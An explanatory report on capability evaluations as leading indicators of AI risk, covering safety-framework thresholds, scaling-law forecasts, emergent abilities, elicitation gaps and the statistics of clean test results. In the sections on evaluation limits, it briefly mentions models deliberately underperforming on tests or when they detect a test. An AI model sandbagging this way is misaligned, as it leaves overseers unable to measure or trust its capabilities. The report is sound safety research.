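# Capability evaluations as leading indicators of AI risk: what they can predict

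## Leading and lagging indicators, and where capability evaluations fit

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The evaluations that matter for safety test for abilities that would make serious harm possible, such as carrying out a cyberattack or guiding someone through the production of a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run them on new models, usually before release. They are meant to give early warning, so that a developer that finds a dangerous ability can add safeguards or hold the model back before anyone misuses it.

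The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In one of its examples, testers give people without specialist training a simulated version of a core sequence of steps in a biological attack. Some work with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so developers often begin with cheaper tests. They may compare the new model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model they already consider safe, or test a single skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker.

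### Capability thresholds

An evaluation score doesn't by itself commit a developer to act, so since September 2023 AI companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do on finding them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI, for example, has two. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented means of causing severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

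When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its framework in February, it described the underlying principle as if-then commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. It activated one such set of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the change by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised in the original framework to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before the next level. The present commitments are looser. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, lists the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

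Lawmakers have also adopted thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high.

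### Leading and lagging indicators in hazardous industries

Operators of chemical plants have faced a similar problem for much longer. They distinguish leading indicators, which warn of harm before it occurs, from lagging indicators, which measure failures that have already occurred. An influential account is *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, produced with the Chemical Industries Association. The regulator complained that too many companies relied on records of failure, and so learned of weaknesses only after something had gone wrong.

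HSE starts from the idea that a major accident happens when several layers of protection, such as inspection, staff training and alarms, fail at the same time. For every critical layer, the operator chooses at least one leading and one lagging indicator. The leading indicator comes from a routine check that people are doing the work the layer depends on. The lagging indicator counts how often the layer failed, whether or not anyone was harmed. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

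For example, a storage tank may have an alarm that should sound before the tank overflows. The percentage of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule is a leading indicator, and the number of alarms that fail in use is a lagging one. The operator can compare the two to check its measurements. If staff complete every test and alarms still fail in use, the system of control is not working. If the alarms work even though staff neglect the tests, HSE suspects that the operator is measuring something too remote from the control that matters.

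The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than the alarm example suggests. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) sorted the regulator's indicators into three types: measures of safety activity (type A), failures that staff find in testing (type B), and failures in use (type C). Hopkins found that the regulator had classified these indicators in three incompatible ways.

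| Type | Alarm example | HSE's formal definition | Most of its examples | Its distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B: failures found in testing | Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C: failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

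Type B is hard to classify as leading or lagging. A failed alarm test can be seen as a leading indicator because no tank has overflowed yet. It can also be seen as a lagging one because the alarm has already failed, and the plant has been running without a working alarm for some unknown time. HSE's lagging indicator for alarms counts those that fail "either in use or during testing".

Hopkins saw little point in settling the labels. He thought it mattered more whether the events occur often enough to give a meaningful rate. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's yearly count of leaks and spills had risen from 399 to 607 in two years. Leaks are failures in use, and so lagging indicators by any of the definitions, but the increase was still a good sign that safety was deteriorating. A single site can go many years without an explosion, so neither the absence of explosions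 nor a single one is much evidence of a trend. A regulator watching a whole industry may have enough deaths to compute a rate even where a single site has none. Hopkins advises counting the undesired events themselves where possible, and moving back along the chain of causes only as far as necessary to find something frequent enough to count.

### Evaluations as indicators

Neither HSE nor Hopkins was writing about AI, so placing capability evaluations in this scheme requires interpretation. Running the evaluations on schedule corresponds to type A, a model crossing a capability threshold in a test to type B, and a real case of misuse to type C.

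Hopkins was especially wary of type A because managers can increase the quantity of an activity by letting its quality fall, without being dishonest. Similarly, a developer may run every test on time but put little work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, further training or more computation. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine addressed when or how often evaluations take place, but only seven expressed an intention to elicit the model's full capabilities.

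The label "leading indicator" means little unless one says what the indicator leads. Like the failed alarm test, a crossed threshold can be read as either leading or lagging. It leads the harm because it comes before misuse, but it lags the research that produced the dangerous ability because it comes after the model has acquired that ability. On the second reading, a clean result (an evaluation in which testers did not observe the dangerous capability) is only an absence of lagging evidence. The Frontier Model Forum uses "leading indicators" differently, for signs that come before the dangerous ability itself, such as results on broad tests of knowledge. During training, developers can also track how well a model predicts the next piece of a scientific text.

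Anthropic faced this difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective scale grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow roughly eighty-one-fold in a doubled year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the matter through Anthropic's securities filings, in which the company acknowledged that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A trend in test scores shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In a filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Relying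 on expectations allows an earlier decision but gives outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Real misuse would be the most direct evidence, but Hopkins's argument about rates explains why developers cannot simply wait for it. A catastrophe involving AI would be too rare to show a trend and too harmful to learn from. Less serious misuse may be frequent enough to count, and his reasoning favours counting it where it is. A given model crosses a given capability threshold only once, so its crossing does not provide a rate either. The crossing is closer to what Hopkins calls a precursor event, such as the unusual cold-temperature incident that preceded the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. He thought companies should act on such warnings even where they make poor performance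 indicators.

### A growing hazard

The comparison with chemical plants has an important limit, because the hazard changes much more in AI. HSE assumes that controls decay as valves corrode, procedures go out of date and staff forget their training. The hazard behind the controls mostly stays the same. The storage site in the guide's worked example holds hexane, methanol and concentrated sulphuric acid, which are as dangerous in one year as in the next, and the operator knows what they are. Plants do change, so the regulator tells operators to review their indicators every few years. But each new generation of AI models may be able to do things that the previous one could not, and the developer has to test the model to find out what they are.

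*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) distinguishes key risk indicators from key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, the most important being the model's level of ability. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass a model's restrictions. The framework pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the control threshold or stop development until it can.

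The link between them is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society or the developer is prepared to accept. In symbols, let R(k, c) be the estimated risk from a model with ability k under controls of strength c, and let T be the tolerance. The developer needs

R(k, c) ≤ T.

Risk rises with ability (k) and falls with the strength of control (c), so any given ability and tolerance for risk imply a minimum strength of control. The operator of a chemical plant can usually treat k as fixed and watch for a fall in c. An AI developer also has to watch for a rise in k, because safeguards that were adequate for the last model may be too weak for the next one even if they haven't weakened. Safeguards can also become less effective over time, because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

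In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that such quantitative links are still difficult to draw with current methods. This matters because the scheme depends on knowing how risk changes with the score. Without that knowledge, a developer can see that a score has risen but not how much more protection is needed.

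### Three inferences

Using a capability evaluation as an early warning requires reasoning from earlier models to later ones, from a test score to what the model can really do, and from that ability to harm. An error in any of these inferences can produce a false alarm or a missed warning.

Developers need to reason from earlier models to later ones because safeguards take time to build. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run. They also want developers to predict which thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or training computation. Testing is slow too. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models are available before studies of this kind finish, so the results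 no longer describe the model of most concern. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists reliable forecasts of future capabilities among the things evaluations cannot provide.

According to the same paper, evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, which makes it harder to infer ability from a score. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers elicited it poorly, or that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for refusals and sandbagging, and also for the opposite error, in which a model scores well because the test questions were in its training data. Developers can allow for the uncertainty that remains after these checks by acting at a score somewhat below the level they consider dangerous.

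Even an accurate measurement of a model's ability does not establish how much harm the model will cause. A model that can explain a laboratory procedure does not supply the materials or the manual skill to carry it out. Testing the model also cannot show whether the explanation was what an attacker lacked, which requires a judgement about attackers. The risk of harm also depends on the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. Two models with identical scores can carry very different risks if one company guards its model well and the other lets anyone download it.

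## Forecasting capabilities from scale, and the dispute over emergent abilities

Before training a large model, developers can forecast its loss, which is its average error in predicting text, better than anything else about it. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Researchers average these values over a large body of text.

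Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation on training. A common scaling law is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. To make a forecast, the developer trains several small models by the same method, fits a, b and c to their losses, and calculates the loss at a much larger C.

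OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training.

### From loss to task scores

A developer cannot tell from a forecast of loss whether the model will be able to write working attack code. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and very little of that text bears on any one task. To predict success on a task, the developer also needs to know how the task score changes with loss or computation, and that relationship is much less regular than the trend in loss.

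OpenAI attempted this further step with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and forecast the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. The fitted relationship was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is an average over problems and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

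The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method applies only to problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. Safety teams, however, most want to know about the tasks that today's models almost never complete.

OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example. In this task, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether taking it was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

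### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a chart of score against training computation, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with up to about 10^22 operations, but much better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

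The benefits of a prompting technique could also emerge with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 operations. A tester who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it didn't help.

Experts can easily misread a model's failure. One example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the architectural change they had proposed, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

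If a dangerous ability emerged in this way, tests of smaller models would show no sign of it, and a trend line through their scores would stay flat. The developer would discover the ability only after training a model that had it. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility, giving inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as examples of risks that might exist only in future models.

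"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also warns that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A warning system based only on model size or computation would miss such a case.

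### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L. For an answer of 30 tokens this gives:

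| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 55% |

From the first row to the second, the number of wrong tokens halves, but the score for whole answers stays near zero. From the second row to the last, that score rises from 4% to 55%. A researcher who records only whole answers would report a sudden new ability, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady progress.

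Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model in the first row gets about one answer in 800 right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but their simple model produces curves that look much like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores jumped with model size when only exact answers earned credit. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers.

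Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of 39 BIG-Bench metrics showed signs of emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. For the LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

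They also deliberately produced emergence in vision models, where nobody had reported it. Among small networks trained to classify handwritten characters, accuracy rose gradually with network size. When the researchers counted a success only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the ability appeared to emerge suddenly at a certain size.

Their screening measure for BIG-Bench deserves some caution because it picks out jumps that follow a flat stretch. It divides the total rise in score by the typical step between one model and the next, so four models scoring 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% would get 8, while four scoring 10%, 11%, 10% and 90% would get 80. A developer who had seen only the first three models would be badly surprised by the fourth in either case, since a straight line through 10%, 20% and 30% gives only 40%.

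### Whether a smoother metric gives warning

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Their argument helps forecasters when small models already show a measurable signal. If small models do so poorly on a task that no metric, however fine, can distinguish their attempts from noise, forecasters have nothing to extrapolate. The 15 problems OpenAI omitted illustrate this difficulty.

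Even with a signal, the forecast has to be precise. In the 30-token example, predicting p = 0.95 when the true value is 0.98 gives an error of only three percentage points in p but about 33 in the success rate.

Harm usually depends on completing a whole task. If a cyberattack has 30 steps and every one must work, its chance of success follows the steep curve, with steps in place of tokens. A smoother metric would make the chart easier to extrapolate, but the danger would rise just as abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that looks abrupt on a binary metric and continuous on a finer one should still count as emergent. For early warning, the label matters less than whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

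The calculation can also make a model look safer than it is. An attacker who succeeds 4% of the time but can make 20 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Models may also correct their own mistakes, which the formula leaves out. The value of p at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on how many steps the task has and how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back, neither of which a benchmark score provides.

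### Abilities that stay flat on smooth metrics

Some abilities may appear abruptly whatever the metric. Wei and colleagues suggested that a task requiring a given number of sequential steps might need a network with at least a proportionate number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if they have a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that all emergence comes from scoring, but it does not show how often useful or dangerous abilities have such a minimum.

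Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for thresholds in ordinary language tasks in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

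The threshold persisted on smoother metrics. On the examination questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. The models were learning to spread their guesses evenly and had not yet begun to learn the answers, but a forecaster could easily have mistaken the improving score for early progress.

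Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If η is the loss threshold and training data are held fixed, a scaling law of the form L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α implies that the ability appears at a model size of

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain at unlimited size. With a known η, a developer could turn a forecast of loss into a forecast of when the ability will appear. But Du and colleagues found η by training models past it, which is too late for a dangerous ability that no model yet has. Loss values from different training texts are also not directly comparable, so a threshold that one company finds may not apply to another's models.

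Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Predicting a model's score requires predicting the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6.

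The researchers measured this loss of predictability using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On a set of difficult school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to account for the wrong options, this was true of only 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though it had replaced apparent emergence with smooth curves in the 2023 paper.

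### Newer forecasting methods

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a meta-analysis of existing data, found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Researchers have since tried several ways to improve such forecasts, mostly using small or openly available models and ordinary benchmarks, so OpenAI's coding forecast remains the one example here of a developer predicting a frontier model's task scores in advance. Neither that forecast nor the newer ones concern a dangerous capability.

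One approach predicts the best score developers are likely to reach with a given amount of computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so that only 2% of models at any level of computation should score above it. At 10^24 operations, the curve for a set of hard mathematics problems gives a score of 54%.

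They then fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, so a forecast from computation alone would have been too low. The check also covered only levels of computation that the earlier models had already reached, whereas a frontier developer needs to know what happens at a larger scale.

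To get more signal from weak models, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token, with extra emphasis on informative points such as rare tokens. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the solution up to that point. Across 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a combination of such measures ranked the models on unfamiliar reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. In a separate experiment, the measures roughly halved the error in forecasting later scores from early in training, over an 18-fold increase in computation. To apply the method to a dangerous capability, someone would have to write or generate solutions to the dangerous task, and even a correct ranking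 would not show which models were dangerous.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fitted formula with a neural network that learned from the training histories of other models. After observing the first 20% of a run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula had an error of 3.56 points, even when given the true future loss. The standard formulas' error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. A developer that changes its architecture or training data should therefore expect its old fits to become less accurate. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters.

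Poor tuning of small models may explain part of the difficulty in forecasting from them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. They still caution that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate loss, and that abilities can be hard to predict even when loss is predictable.

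Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether a model's internal mechanisms can predict when it will acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Before a model acquires this ability, it forms a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when the mechanism formed in each. It appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 15% of the run. Training loss predicted the order in which the runs would acquire induction equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

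Howe also checked for false alarms by training 15 models that could not learn induction, because the data contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, it went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. With its settings fixed in advance, the original rule correctly predicted the timing in all 10 runs of a new configuration and in 9 of 10 runs in a new language.

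Howe's study is unusually careful evidence that warning signs can precede an ability that appears abruptly, but it covers one harmless ability in very small models. Howe says the result does not establish that the method would work on frontier models. Most of the abilities that worry safety researchers have no known internal precursor. Howe measured the method's errors using repeated training runs and versions of the model deliberately made incapable of the ability, whereas a frontier developer trains a large model once, without such comparisons. A change in the training method can also alter the interval between the alarm and the ability's appearance.

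## What a clean evaluation result shows

Forecasts of dangerous abilities are still unreliable, so developers have to test each model after training it. A clean result is stronger evidence that the model lacks these abilities if the developers elicited its abilities well and made many attempts.

### How scores depend on elicitation

A score depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers gave the model, as well as on the model itself. The elicitation gap, the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it can do with better elicitation, can be very large. On CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. With better supporting software from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given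 several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite this case to show that testers have no principled way of knowing when they have reached a model's full ability.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements by the extra training computation that would have produced the same gain. If an enhanced model trained with computation C performs as well as an ordinary one trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20.

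Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The low cost matters more than the exact figures because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford to improve one after its release.

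Newer models can also work on a task for hours, so their scores depend on how much computation the testers allow. In experiments for its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security company Irregular, let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. An attempt with the largest budget cost about $10 on average, which an ordinary attacker could easily afford.

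AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress in hacking over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) acknowledges that this cap and the simple supporting software make the results understate what models can do. AISI keeps the cap to compare models from different years. Without it, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

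AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) indicates roughly how much a token cap can understate capability. At an 80% success rate, the frontier time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. A cap affects long tasks most, because the computation a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

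Larger inference budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised budgets well above those that testers typically use. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. They rose by about one point or less on two software engineering benchmarks and a medical one. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. All ten models that attempted a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

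On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers raised their scores by 25 points if they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they did not. Attackers often get such feedback because they can see whether an exploit worked. Defenders may benefit less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on the hacking tasks of Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of budget separately for each ability.

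AISI treats any score on a still-rising curve as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". This is sensible, but the result is a bound only for the tools and budget OpenAI used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21% of academic papers on reasoning models even disclosed whether reasoning was on. A model may also underperform when it detects a test.

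### The statistics of zero successes

Chance also limits what a clean result can show, even with excellent elicitation. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After 100 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3%.

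For other large values of n, the bound is about 3/n.

A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never succeeding in a test of 100 independent attempts. If an attacker then made another 100 independent attempts, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur writes about tests that count harmful outputs, but the same calculation applies to successes at a dangerous task. It compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harm at a high rate p₁ or at a lower, acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

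Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

The odds of the high rate after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is near 1, the test barely changes the odds. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. The table shows how the test changes the beliefs of someone who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely.

| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate after one harmful output in 520 |
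|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is thus strong evidence when the harm would be fairly common and almost worthless when it would be rare. For the rates in the first row, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence for the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean test would outweigh a failure found elsewhere. One reproducible harmful output is enough to show that the model can produce it, whereas a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't if the output would be rare anyway.

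The number of prompts a test needs also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should require Λ to be 0.01 or less. This takes 915 clean prompts for the rates in the first row of the table, 9,204 for the second and 92,097 for the third.

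These numbers are valid only if every prompt is an independent trial. Benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation is likely to refuse the rest. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The calculation also covers only the kind of prompt in the test, so it places no limit on how often attackers could succeed with other kinds, however many clean results there are.

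*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester sets the highest acceptable success rate, then checks whether the results justify concluding that the true rate is lower. For example, ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent attempts without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose checking the evidence as it accumulates and stopping once it is sufficient, which requires up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

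### Better tests instead of larger ones

For rare harms, making the test better at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones is more efficient than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team spends a whole campaign trying to get a harmful result from a model, and succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to provide the same evidence, if dangerous models produce one on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%.

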